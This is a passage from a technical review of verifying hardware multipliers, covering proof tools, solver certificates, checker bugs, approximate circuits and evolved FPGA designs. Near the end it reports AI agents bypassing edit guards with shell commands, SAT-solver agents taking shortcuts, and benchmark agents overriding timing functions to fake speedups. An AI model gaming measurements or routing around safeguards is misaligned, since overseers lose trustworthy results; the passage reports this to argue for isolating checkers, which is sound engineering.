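Multipliers with Brent-Kung, Ladner-Fischer or Kogge-Stone adders, which are classic prefix graphs, don't take much longer to verify than those with ripple-carry adders. TalisMan2 verifies a Kogge-Stone design in 8 seconds, while the previous version of TalisMan needed 206. Designs with carry-lookahead adders remain the hardest to verify. Kaufmann and Saccomani, who used slower machines, counted up to 44,031 guessed relations for one such design.

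### Rewriting with rules proved in ACL2

Engineers can also verify multipliers inside a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. VeSCMul does this in the theorem prover ACL2. It describes the bits of a multiplier with two functions, s(x) for the remainder when x is divided by 2 and c(x) for the whole part of x/2. A full adder's outputs are then s(x + y + z) and c(x + y + z). The tool simplifies such expressions with rules like

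c(x + y) = c(x) + c(s(x) + y),

until the circuit and the specification have the same form. The rule holds for all whole numbers. For x = 3 and y = 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1 + 1.

Temel's *Verified Implementation of an Efficient Term-Rewriting Algorithm for Multiplier Verification on ACL2* (2022) describes a proof in ACL2 that the algorithm itself is correct. If ACL2 is sound, a bug in the algorithm therefore can't produce a false proof. AMulet2 and TalisMan2 have no such proof of correctness.

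Kaufmann and Biere noted in 2023 that the theorem-prover approach needed a netlist still divided into modules, but synthesis often removes these divisions. Temel writes in *Formal Verification of Booth Radix-8 and Radix-16 Multipliers* that both rewriting and algebra scale poorly to Booth encodings that read larger groups of bits. Designers may prefer these encodings where low power matters, and some commercial chips use them.

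Arm also uses ACL2 but divides the work differently. Its engineers first write a model of the circuit in a restricted form of C++, and a commercial equivalence checker compares this model with the design. A program then translates the model into ACL2, where the engineers prove that it multiplies correctly. They used to face a trade-off, because a model that closely resembles the circuit is easy to compare with it but hard to reason about, while an abstract model is easy to reason about but hard to compare with the circuit.

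*On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* describes Mayank Manjrekar's tool ctv-cp, which largely removes this trade-off for compressor trees. The tool splits the model's result into individual bits and their place values. Wherever it finds the sum of three bits in one column and the carry of the same three bits in the next, it replaces both with the three original bits. Repeating this undoes the compressors one by one until only the partial products remain. The proof takes less than a second for 64-bit Wallace and Dadda trees, the largest that Arm has tried.

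The model can therefore use the same tree as the circuit, however unusual that tree is. This makes the approach promising for learned compressor trees, which don't match any classic reference. The approach doesn't cover the generation of partial products, where an error in Booth encoding would occur, so engineers still have to prove that part separately.

### Multipliers rearranged by synthesis

Logic synthesis can merge gates from neighbouring compressors, so the sum and carry of a full adder may no longer exist as separate signals. The tool then cannot replace them together, so products that should have cancelled build up instead.

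Chen and colleagues measured the effect on multipliers of 64 different architectures, each optimized with one of two ABC commands, dc2 or resyn3. They allowed one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per circuit. The table shows how many of the 64 circuits each tool verified:

| Tool | 64 bits, dc2 | 64 bits, resyn3 | 128 bits, dc2 | 128 bits, resyn3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMulet2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 26 | 54 | 26 | 44 |
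| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 52 | 55 | 39 | 45 |
| ReVEAL | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63 |

AMulet2 recognizes the parts of a multiplier by their usual patterns of gates, but synthesis destroys those patterns. RevSCA-2.0 tries to recover the half and full adders first. It reported nine correct circuits as faulty, which Chen and colleagues attribute to bugs in this recovery step. Such a false alarm would make an optimizer discard a good design.

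DynPhaseOrderOpt, presented in *Symbolic Computer Algebra for Multipliers Revisited* (Konrad and Scholl, 2024), relies less on recognizing parts. It chooses the order of the substitutions as it runs and, for each signal, whether to use the signal or its inverse. Using the inverse can make a polynomial much shorter. The OR of thirty signals, written as a polynomial in those signals, has more than a billion terms, but its inverse is the single product x₁′x₂′…x₃₀′, where x′ stands for 1 − x.

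The tools have such different strengths that one may finish in a second where another times out. Hofstadler and Kaufmann's measurements, together with the later ones for TalisMan2, include these two 64-bit multipliers:

| Multiplier | AMulet2 | DynPhaseOrderOpt | TalisMan2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth encoding and Kogge-Stone adder, not synthesized | 0.6 s | 52.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Simple array multiplier after heavy synthesis | over 300 s | 1.1 s | 2.3 s |

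TalisMan2 verified all 15 synthesized multipliers in its tests, at widths of 32, 64 and 128 bits, but they were all versions of the same basic design, with ordinary partial products, an array of compressors and a ripple-carry adder. Chen and colleagues tested far more architectures but did not include TalisMan2, so its performance on synthesized multipliers with prefix adders remains uncertain.

ReVEAL, described earlier, compares the rearranged circuit with a clean reference that AMulet2 has already verified. This avoids running algebra on the rearranged circuit and uses AMulet2 on the clean form, where it works well.

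RefSCAT also combines algebra with SAT but builds a reference for each circuit instead of choosing one from a library. It finds the boundaries of the adders in the optimized multiplier, reconstructs an adder tree from them, verifies the reconstruction by algebra and compares it with the original circuit. According to Chen and colleagues, RefSCAT took 127 to 2,519 seconds on eight heavily optimized 128-bit multipliers, while ReVEAL took 25 to 212. RefSCAT was faster on one of the eight. The comparison is approximate because RefSCAT is not publicly available and its times come from its developers' paper.

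RefSCAT spends much of its time finding the adder boundaries, and Chen and colleagues say it can't handle Booth encoding. Its basic idea may still suit learned designs better than ReVEAL's, because a reconstructed reference would follow the circuit's compressor tree even if no library contains that tree.

### Proofs of machine-designed multipliers

Xue and colleagues used the algebraic tool RevSCA-2.0 to verify multipliers from AC-Refiner and its learned competitors before synthesis. No paper on the learned multiplier systems described earlier reports an algebraic proof of the gates after synthesis. The papers on TalisMan2 and ReVEAL report tests only on circuits from conventional generators and synthesis scripts.

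Learned multipliers should be among the easier cases to verify with algebra before synthesis, because every compressor satisfies its linear relation no matter how RL-MUL or AC-Refiner arranges the tree. An engineer can therefore prove the unsynthesized version correct by algebra, then use it as the reference for a SAT-based check.

An optimizer that works directly on gates may leave no such clean version. OptiMult's component for 2p₂q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₁q₂ gives an idea of what a tool would then face. It isn't a standard compressor, so a search for half and full adders would miss it. If its outputs are z₂, z₁ and z₀, however, they still satisfy

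4z₂ + 2z₁ + z₀ = 2p₂q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₁q₂,

which is linear in the partial products. TalisMan2 could in principle guess this relation and prove it, provided that the piece of circuit it examines reaches back to the bits of p and q, which create the link between the three products. If an optimizer mixed many such components together, the tool would need larger pieces, and its predecessor already slowed down considerably on pieces with more than 5,000 gates.

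## Certificates, and what must still be trusted

An equivalence checker is a large program. The public version of ABC, whose cec command checked several of the learned designs, has about 850,000 lines of code, according to Yu and Ren. When a checker reports a difference, an engineer can check the result by simulating both circuits on the counterexample. A report that two circuits are equivalent comes with nothing to inspect, so a bug in the checker can let a faulty design through unnoticed.

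### Bugs in checkers, synthesis tools and solvers

In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial equivalence checkers that compare a circuit with a specification in C++ or SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. Arm uses a checker of this general kind for its multiplier models.

The researchers' tool, Equifuzz, generates a random SystemC program without inputs, so the program's output is a constant. Equifuzz runs the program to find this constant, then has the checker compare the program with a trivial circuit that outputs the same constant. Any answer except "equivalent" suggests a bug. By itself, such a bug would only make the checker reject good designs, but the checker's counterexample contains the wrong value it computed. The researchers built a second circuit that output this value, and the checker wrongly reported that the program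 was equivalent to it.

In one case, the program stored −1 as 11111111.00, a fixed-point number with eight bits before the binary point and two after it. It then converted the number to an unsigned eight-bit integer. The conversion should drop the last two bits and give 11111111, or 255. The checker instead accepted the lowest eight of the ten bits, 11111100, or 252.

Equifuzz found 16 bugs, nine of which led to false verdicts of equivalence. Each bug appeared only when at least two language features were combined, which may explain why the vendors' own tests had missed them. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs.

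The published examples mostly concern how the checkers interpret SystemC, and a checker that compares two AIGs has much less to interpret. But the AIGs have to be produced by some tool, and synthesis tools have bugs too. For RL-MUL 2.0, the synthesis tool Yosys translated the Verilog. Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, synthesized random Verilog programs and checked each netlist against its source. Only Quartus Prime produced no netlists that differed from the design, while Yosys, Vivado and XST all produced some. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, created equivalent variants of a circuit by inserting logic from older designs. They reported 15 bugs within five months, and the vendors confirmed nine as new.

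Solvers can also be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, compared several solvers with independent methods, such as trying every possibility. Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, both solvers for fixed-width binary numbers, handled formulas that defined several names at once incorrectly, and reported that some had no solution when they did. In a miter, this error would make two different circuits appear equivalent.

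Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are dangerous in practice. An accidental design error would have to coincide with a checker bug that hides it, which should be rare. But an optimizer makes this coincidence more likely, because its search will tend to select any small, faulty circuit that the bug lets through. CircuitVAE's search exploited errors in its cost predictor in much the same way.

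### LRAT certificates

A certificate makes it unnecessary to trust the solver. The solver writes down its proof, and a much smaller program checks every line. LRAT is a common format for SAT proofs. As an example, take the earlier comparison of (ab)c with a(bc), and number its 14 clauses:

```
 1 (x' + a)     2 (x' + b)     3 (x + a' + b')
 4 (F' + x)     5 (F' + c)     6 (F + x' + c')
 7 (y' + b)     8 (y' + c)     9 (y + b' + c')
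10 (G' + a)    11 (G' + y)    12 (G + a' + y')
13 (F + G)     14 (F' + G')

Proof          Clauses to use, in order
15 (F')        4, 5, 1, 2, 9, 12, 14
16 (empty)     15, 13, 10, 11, 7, 8, 3, 6
```

To check line 15, the checker assumes the opposite, F = 1, and goes through the listed clauses. Each of the first six forces one more signal to be 1, and these values violate clause 14, so F must be 0. For line 16, the checker starts from F = 0 and reaches a contradiction at clause 6, which completes the proof.

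The proof lists each clause the checker needs. The older DRAT format omits these lists, so the checker has to search for the clauses.

Even such simple checkers have had bugs. Philipp found that lrat-check accepted an empty clause with no list of clauses to support it. It therefore wrongly accepted a proof that (p + q)(p′ + q) has no solution, although q = 1 satisfies both clauses. Another checker, drat-trim, also accepted a false proof because it read −010 as −8, since some programming languages treat numbers with a leading zero as base eight.

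LRAT checkers are small enough for people or AI systems to prove them correct. Philipp had AI agents write two and prove that each accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. No human reviewed the code. The LRAT specification takes only 26 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. The faster checker matches the speed of the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread.

### PAC certificates

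The Practical Algebraic Calculus (PAC) does the same for algebraic proofs. A PAC certificate begins with axioms, which are polynomials assumed to be 0. Each step multiplies axioms or earlier results by chosen factors and adds the products. If the axioms are 0, every result is 0 too. The last result should be the specification polynomial.

Here is part of a certificate for the 2-bit multiplier from the section on algebra, with its two half adders as axioms:

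```
Axioms
A1 = m3·c − s3
A2 = m3 + c − 2·m3·c − s2
A3 = m1·m2 − c
A4 = m1 + m2 − 2·m1·m2 − s1

Steps
q1 = −8·A1 − 4·A2 = 8·s3 + 4·s2 − 4·m3 − 4·c
q2 = −4·A3 − 2·A4 = 4·c + 2·s1 − 2·m1 − 2·m2
q3 = q1 + q2      = 8·s3 + 4·s2 + 2·s1 − 4·m3 − 2·m1 − 2·m2
```

A final step brings in s₀ and the four partial products to give the specification polynomial. The checker only has to recompute each sum. With the faulty OR gate from the same section, the first step would leave an extra −4m₃c, and the checker would reject it.

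Kaufmann and Saccomani note that Konrad and Scholl's tool writes PAC certificates of up to 365 gigabytes for 64-bit multipliers.

### How two valid certificates can miss the circuit

AMulet2 and TalisMan2 combine algebra with SAT solving, so a complete record of a verification needs both kinds of certificate. Kaufmann and Saccomani point out that both certificates can be valid even when the multiplier is wrong.

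The verification tool reads the circuit from the input file and writes the axioms for the algebraic proof itself. If it misreads a gate, the PAC checker accepts a correct proof about a different circuit.

The other gap lies between the two proofs. An LRAT checker establishes that a list of clauses has no solution, but it doesn't check what the clauses stand for. Suppose that AMulet2 replaces the final-stage adder with a ripple-carry adder, and a bug then makes it build a miter from two copies of the new adder. The clauses would have no solution, so the LRAT proof would be valid. The PAC proof for the simplified multiplier would also be valid, but neither proof would cover the original adder.

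Philipp found a real case of this kind in Sundance, a new solver for program verification. Its input can contain temporary assumptions that later commands withdraw. Sundance ignored those commands, so when a script assumed x = 1, withdrew it and then assumed x = 2, the solver reported a contradiction. The LRAT proof correctly showed that x = 1 and x = 2 contradict each other, so Philipp's verified checker accepted it, even though the script had withdrawn x = 1.

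### Five obligations and one theorem

Kaufmann and Saccomani closed both gaps by combining the certificates in Lean, whose small proof-checking program is called the kernel. They divided the correctness of a multiplier into five statements:

1. The circuit in the input file and the circuit in the certificate give the same outputs for every input.
2. Every axiom in the certificate equals 0 for every input to the certificate's circuit.
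3. Every step in the certificate adds up.
4. The final polynomial always has the same value as the specification polynomial.
5. If that value is 0 modulo 2²ⁿ, the circuit's output is exactly a × b.

Together, these prove the multiplier correct. If the axioms are 0 and the steps are correct, the final polynomial is 0, and so is the specification polynomial. The certificate's circuit therefore multiplies correctly, and so does the circuit in the input file, because it has the same outputs. An ordinary PAC checker verifies only that the steps are correct.

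Lean reads the circuit from the input file itself and calculates the gate polynomials, so it doesn't rely on the verification tool to parse the circuit correctly. It also writes its own clauses for each SAT problem and checks the LRAT proof against them. If the tool used different clauses, the clause numbers in its proof would refer to the wrong clauses and the check would fail.

The two methods use SAT to prove different statements. AMulet2 replaces an adder in the circuit, so it needs an LRAT proof that the old and new circuits have the same outputs. The original check compared the two adders in isolation, so it did not show that the new adder was connected in the same way as the old one. In the new version of the check, AMulet2 also supplies a list that matches each copied gate to its original. Lean checks every entry, and the SAT proof then has to cover only the two adders as they are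 connected in their circuits.

TalisMan2 keeps the original gates but adds guessed relations to the axioms, so each relation needs its own LRAT proof. The certificates used 62 to 16,997 relations per multiplier.

Kaufmann and Saccomani first tried turning every PAC step into a separate Lean theorem, but an 8-bit multiplier with 607 steps already took 80 seconds. They then wrote a checking function and proved once that it accepts only valid certificates. Lean now just runs this function for each multiplier.

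With this approach, they certified all 192 of the standard 64-bit multipliers by both methods:

| | AMulet2 | TalisMan2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers certified | 192 of 192 | 192 of 192 |
| Median extra time to write the certificates | 0.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Typical time for Lean to check a design | 16–34 s | 33 s |
| Longest time for Lean to check a design | 396 s | 359 s |

Checking a proof can take much less time than finding it. TalisMan2 took up to 350 seconds to verify multipliers with carry-lookahead adders, while Lean checked the resulting certificates in 20 to 54 seconds. The designs that took longest to check had compressor trees built from larger counters, which take seven bits at a time.

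Half a minute per design is probably too slow for every candidate in a search, but it is acceptable for the few designs that engineers intend to use. They could run a fast, unverified checker during the search and certify only the final circuits. The papers on learned multipliers described earlier report verdicts from checking tools but no certificates.

### What remains trusted

The Lean theorem does not depend on AMulet2, TalisMan2 or the SAT solver. An error in any of them can only make the check fail. An engineer who relies on the theorem still has to trust:

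- the Lean kernel and the standard axioms of its logic
- the Lean compiler, and the code that runs the compiled program, for the single run of the checking function
- the part of the Lean code that reads the circuit file
- the operand layout, a list of which inputs are the bits of a and which are the bits of b
- the specification, which defines what it means for a circuit to multiply

The kernel could in principle run the checking function itself, which would make the compiler unnecessary. But it took 6.1 seconds to check a PAC certificate for a 1-bit multiplier, which is a single AND gate, and used more than 40 gigabytes of memory on one for a 2-bit multiplier. Compiled code checked the same certificates in at most 0.2 seconds.

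The file reader and the operand layout determine what the theorem means. The circuit file need not record which inputs belong to which number, so the untrusted tool supplies the layout. If the layout listed the bits of *a* in reverse order, Lean could certify a circuit that reads *a* backwards. An engineer can catch this by reading the layout's two short lists.

A proof checker can also fail at the last step, when it reports the result. In a test of Philipp's LRAT checker, a deliberately altered version with its two exit commands swapped still passed verification, because the theorem did not yet cover those commands. The altered version printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit command and froze the code that prints the message.

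### Keeping the checker separate from the optimizer

A checker can also become unreliable during a search if the optimizer can change it. In Yu and Ren's system, the agents edit ABC, the program that also contains the commands that check their work. Each coding agent may change only the directories for its own part of the code. Yu and Ren do not report whether the checks ran in the edited program or in an untouched copy, and they report no case in which an edit affected a check.

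Restricting edits to certain directories reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because different parts of ABC share data structures. Yu and Ren write that small changes in one part often affect others unpredictably. For example, an edit could damage the table used for structural hashing, so that ABC treated a AND (NOT b) as the same gate as a AND b. Synthesis would then merge the two gates and produce a smaller, faulty circuit. If the checker built its miter with the same table, it would merge them too and find no difference, and the system would record the faulty circuit as an improvement.

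Restrictions on editing can also be hard to enforce. Philipp's system blocked agents from changing protected files with their editing tools, but a test showed that ordinary shell commands could still change them. Another time, a guard blocked an agent from deleting a leftover copy of some code. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, and a separate safeguard stopped it. The agent had a legitimate task and was not trying to corrupt a check.

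The simplest remedy is to choose a checker before the search begins and run it where the optimizer cannot modify it. Its result then depends only on the circuits it receives. For Yu and Ren's system, an unmodified copy of the original ABC would prevent edits from affecting the check, although the search could still exploit bugs already in the original. With certificates, even the program that finds the proofs can change freely, as long as the small program that checks them stays fixed.

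Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used certificates this way in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, where language-model agents rewrote SAT solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition and went through 70 cycles of changes. A wrong solver could easily look fast by reporting "no solution" without doing the work.

The researchers therefore wrote the verification program by hand before the evolution began. Each new solver first had to compile and pass 115 small tests, then solve a larger set of problems with known answers. If it reported a solution, the system checked it by substituting the values into the formula. If it reported that no solution existed, it had to supply a DRAT proof, which an external checker examined. Only solvers that passed went on to the speed tests.

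These checks caught four versions that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs and 11 that crashed on some of the problems. In an early trial without fixed rules for the agents, 7 of 20 cycles failed, and the agents tried shortcuts such as guessing early that a formula had a solution. Even with the rules, people sometimes had to fix wrong answers and memory errors.

Yu and colleagues report that no solver that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. The best one solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. The tests don't prove the evolved solvers correct in general, but users can require a proof with every "no solution" answer and check it themselves.

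A system that evolves a synthesis tool could do the same. It would build a miter for each new circuit, give it to any solver and accept the circuit only if the solver returns a valid LRAT proof. The program that builds the miter would have to stay fixed too, since a valid proof about the wrong miter would not verify the circuit.

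## What an equivalence proof does not cover

A certified proof of equivalence establishes that C(x) = R(x) for every input x. Designers usually also claim that a new circuit is smaller or faster than existing ones, but the proof does not show this. It also does not show that R was the right function, or that the finished chip will behave like its netlist.

### Errors in the cost estimate

An optimizer scores circuits with an estimator, which can be wrong even when the circuit is correct. In *ML-based AIG Timing Prediction to Enhance Logic Optimization*, Jiang, Yan and Sapatnekar (2024) compared the number of levels in many AIGs of one multiplier with their delay after technology mapping. The correlation was only 0.74. Two AIGs for the same circuit both had 178 gates and 14 levels, but their delays after mapping were 1.75 and 1.33 nanoseconds. An optimizer that only counts gates and levels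 can't tell these two apart, so it may well discard the faster one.

A search makes such errors more harmful because it selects the circuits that the errors make look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 correct circuits all have the same true delay, and the estimator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4%. The circuit with the lowest estimate will typically appear about 13% faster than it is. An equivalence check would still accept it because its logic is correct. PrefixRL's agents had this problem when they trained on a simple formula instead of real synthesis.

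Jiang and colleagues also tried mapping every candidate and scoring it by its real delay. For a multiplier, this gave up to 22.7% less delay at the same area, but the search ran up to 20 times slower. They then trained a model to predict the mapped delay, with an average error of 4% over eight designs. Many of the gains reported for learned adders are no larger than that error, so the final designs still need a full synthesis run.

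An optimizer that submits running code can also tamper with the measurement. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation. Of these, 134 overrode timing functions to report a shorter running time, and another 100 hid work where the timer did not record it. Such programs can still return the right answer, so testing their output would not expose the tampering. An optimizer that can submit only a netlist has no access to the timing tool, which is a good reason for the restriction.

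### How strong the baselines are

A percentage saving depends on the circuit it starts from. Klhufek and Mrazek (2022), in *ArithsGen*, generated several classic multipliers and synthesized them with a commercial tool. These are three of their 16-bit designs, all with a ripple-carry adder or an array of adders:

| Multiplier | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array | 5,258 | 5.63 | 3.87 |
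| Wallace tree | 5,532 | 5.81 | 2.93 |
| Dadda tree | 4,902 | 5.87 | 2.98 |

A Dadda tree compresses only as many bits as it must at each stage, unlike a Wallace tree, and here it was 11% smaller. RL-MUL 2.0 reduced the area of a Wallace tree by at most 9.1%, so an engineer might have saved about as much area by choosing a textbook Dadda tree instead. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tools and widths, but it is consistent with RL-MUL 2.0's much smaller advantage over GOMIL.

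The Wallace multiplier in the table was 5% larger than the array multiplier but consumed 24% less power. This also casts doubt on RL-MUL's use of area as a stand-in for power.

Xue and colleagues compared DOMAC with a stronger baseline, a multiplier written as a*b so that the commercial tool could insert a design from its own library. They synthesized all the circuits with the same tool, cells and range of delay targets.

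Gains can also shrink when the tools and cell library change. Zuo and colleagues found that PrefixAgent's adders reduced the delay of the 16-bit multiply-and-add array described earlier by 10.1% with open-source tools, but by only 0.4% with commercial tools and a different cell library. The area savings fell less, from 2.9% to 1.6%.

One of the designs that Shi and colleagues improved with a language model, a hardware security module, shows the same pattern. Its delay fell by 35% with open-source synthesis, but with a commercial tool only its area fell, by 3%. Before any edits, the versions of the 11 designs synthesized with the commercial tool had on average about a third of the delay and a quarter of the area of the open-source versions. The paper names a single cell library for all its experiments. A fourfold difference in area is surprisingly large for one library, so other settings may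 have differed too, but the choice of tool mattered far more than the edits.

PrefixRL's adders did better, keeping most of their lead in a commercial tool with 8-nanometre cells. However, Roy and colleagues assumed that all input bits arrive at the same time, which is not true of the final-stage adder in a multiplier, and they did not optimize power.

### Errors in the reference

If the reference is wrong, every circuit equivalent to it is wrong in the same way. The division fault in Intel's Pentium processor, the best-known arithmetic fault in a commercial chip, shows how this could happen. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that the Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel offered replacements and took a $475 million charge.

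The Pentium produced its quotient one base-4 digit at a time. At each step it used the leading bits of the remainder r and the divisor d to look up a digit q between −2 and 2 in a table, then calculated

new r = 4r − qd.

The remainder r has to stay between −2d/3 and 2d/3, where d is the divisor, because later quotient digits can't correct a remainder outside that range. Five table entries that should have been 2 were 0. If r is 0.66d, then 4r is 2.64d. With a quotient digit q of 2, the new remainder is 0.64d, which is within the limit. With q = 0, it is 2.64d, which the later digits can't correct.

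If an optimizer had received this divider as its reference, the check would have accepted smaller dividers with the same fault and rejected any that divided correctly. Bhadra's faulty benchmark divider would have had the same effect. According to Intel, the entries went missing when a script transferred the table into the hardware. Comparing the hardware with the original table would therefore have revealed the error, but comparing it with a description made after the transfer would not. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding it.

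Checking the circuit against the mathematics of division, instead of against another circuit, would have exposed the fault. An engineer can state the limit on the remainder as a property and try to prove that every table entry preserves it for all values of r and d that lead to that entry. The proof fails at the five empty entries. The specification polynomial S − A·B similarly lets an engineer check a multiplier against the mathematics of multiplication.

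### Circuits that are allowed to be inexact

Some applications, such as image processing and neural networks, often give nearly the same result when individual multiplications are slightly off, so designers can save area and power with an approximate multiplier. A modified miter can prove that the multiplier's error never exceeds a chosen limit.

The 2-bit multiplier from the section on algebra has eight gates. This version has five:

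```
s0 = a0 AND b0
s1 = (a1 AND b0) OR (a0 AND b1)
s2 = a1 AND b1
```

It is correct for 15 of the 16 input pairs, but it computes 3 × 3 as 7 instead of 9. Its worst-case error is therefore 2. In general, the worst-case error is the largest value of

|R(x) − C(x)|

over all inputs x, with both outputs read as numbers.

*Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* (Češka, Matyáš and colleagues, 2020) explains how to check that this error never exceeds a limit T. Its miter replaces the usual XOR gates with a subtractor, which calculates the difference between the outputs, and a comparator, which outputs 1 if the difference exceeds T in either direction. If a SAT solver proves that the miter can never output 1, the limit holds for every input. For the small multiplier, the solver proves the limit for T = 2 but finds the counterexample 3 × 3 for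 T = 1. *Simulation-Guided Approximate Logic Synthesis Under the Maximum Error Constraint* (2025) describes the same construction with other measures of deviation.

An equivalence check gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't show how often the circuit errs or how large its average error is. Measuring either requires counting inputs, which is harder.

Češka and colleagues used this check in an evolutionary search without a neural network. The search starts with an exact circuit and makes a few random changes to its gates and wires. It keeps the new version if it is no larger than the best so far and the solver proves that its error is within the limit. These are the typical sizes of 16-bit multipliers after six hours, using the best search setting for each limit:

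| Worst-case error, as a share of the largest output | Size compared with the exact multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 71.5% |
| 0.01% | 54.0% |
| 0.1% | 33.2% |
| 1% | 15.7% |

The savings are large, but the error limits are loose in absolute terms. The largest output is about 4.3 billion, so a 0.1% limit allows errors of up to 4.3 million. A multiplier that returned 0 whenever both inputs were below 2,000 could meet that limit. The sizes are sums of gate areas rather than results of synthesis, and the exact multiplier came from Yosys.

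The solver took less than a second on some candidates and several minutes on others with very similar structures. Versions derived from a slow candidate also tended to be slow, so a few could slow the whole search. Češka and colleagues therefore limited the solver's effort and rejected any circuit it could not decide within that limit. For the 0.1% error limit, a search that allowed up to 2,000 backtracks on a variable reduced the circuit to 37% of its original size within an hour, while one that allowed 20,000 only reduced it to 86%. Dividers needed the higher backtrack limit, so the researchers let the search adjust the limit as it ran.

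The starting circuit also affects the result. Klhufek and Mrazek ran a similar search on 8-bit multipliers and found that a Dadda tree with a ripple-carry adder was the best starting circuit for small errors, while a Wallace tree with a carry-lookahead adder was almost always the worst.

In *CircuitsDNA*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) evolved 8-bit multipliers with four accuracy modes, which a two-bit signal selects while the chip is running. Each mode has its own limit on the worst-case error, and one miter checks all four. When the SAT solver runs out of time, the system passes the circuit to a separate process that tries every input. This is quick because an 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 input pairs.

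The exhaustive check was important. With short time limits, fewer than 1% of the solver's checks timed out, but the circuits left undecided made up 81% to 87% of all that passed. A solver can often refute a bad circuit quickly, so the undecided circuits include many good ones. They still need checking, because only 26% of them passed at the shortest limit.

The largest saving came from a multiplier whose least accurate mode may be wrong by up to 12% of the largest output. It was 27% smaller in area than an exact multiplier. In its least accurate mode, the product of area and power was 56% lower on data from an image-recognition network and 93% lower when all possible inputs were weighted equally. Qi and colleagues consider the 56% figure more realistic. Two of their nine multipliers had to be exact in one mode, and both were slightly larger than the ordinary exact multiplier because they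 also contained mode-switching logic.

Qi and colleagues tested the accuracy of neural networks with a different multiplier, which had error limits from 0.1% to 5.5% and saved 10% to 21% of the energy per multiplication. The accuracy results therefore do not apply to the multiplier with the 56% saving. After brief retraining, ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 92.98% to 91.5% in the 5.5% mode. The larger ResNet-50 lost about as much, from 80.86% to 79.5%, in the 0.1% mode. The solver's proof covers each multiplication, but the effect on a whole network was measured by experiment and can differ for other networks and data.

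### A circuit evolved without a digital model

All of these checks assume that a netlist determines what a circuit does. Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a 1996 experiment in which the search didn't have to respect that assumption. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections engineers can set by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit that outputs one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. He allowed it 100 cells and no clock, although the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds each cell takes to react.

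A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the chip, played both tones for five seconds in total, and scored the string only by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. The algorithm had no reference circuit and could connect gates in loops. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

Thompson then fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The gates were working as analogue amplifiers instead of switching cleanly between 0 and 1.

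The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C it had experienced during the search, but began to make errors when the chip was warmer or cooler. Thompson also loaded the final population into another region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He expected similar problems on a different chip but did not test one in this experiment.

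Equivalence checking can't be applied to such a circuit because the same configuration behaves differently in different places and at different temperatures, so it has no single function C(x) to compare with a reference. The search found a very small circuit by using physical effects that digital designers exclude, but those effects also made its behaviour hard to predict. Ordinary chips avoid this problem only because engineers separately verify the conditions that an equivalence proof assumes, namely that signals settle before each clock tick and that the gates work across the permitted range of temperatures and voltages.

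Thompson proposed to make later circuits more robust by scoring each one on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He acknowledged that this might not work, because the search could not try every combination of conditions.

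## Why the arrangement works for these circuits

No equivalence proof could have covered Thompson's circuit, because its behaviour depended on the chip and the temperature. Adders and multipliers don't have this problem, and they have other convenient properties as well. Six conditions may explain why engineers can accept circuits from a program they don't trust:

- The specification is complete and short.
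- The inputs are finite, and the output depends on nothing else, such as memory or surroundings.
- A proof covers every input.
- A rejected proposal costs only computing time.
- A correct fallback always exists.
- The accepted object is the circuit, so nobody needs the optimizer afterwards.

Several of the systems described earlier lack one of these, and their results help to show how much each condition matters.

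### Testing the six conditions

The specification of a multiplier, S − A·B, fits on one line and defines the correct output for every input. This completeness matters more than the short length. Some of CktEvo's reference designs were very long, and a commercial checker could still check edits against them. The RTLLM tests are shorter but leave many outputs unchecked, and some of TTT-RTL's largest savings were on designs with very weak tests. A short specification mainly makes errors in it easier for people to notice. An error in S − A·B would be easy to see, whereas the Pentium reached customers with five entries missing from its division table.

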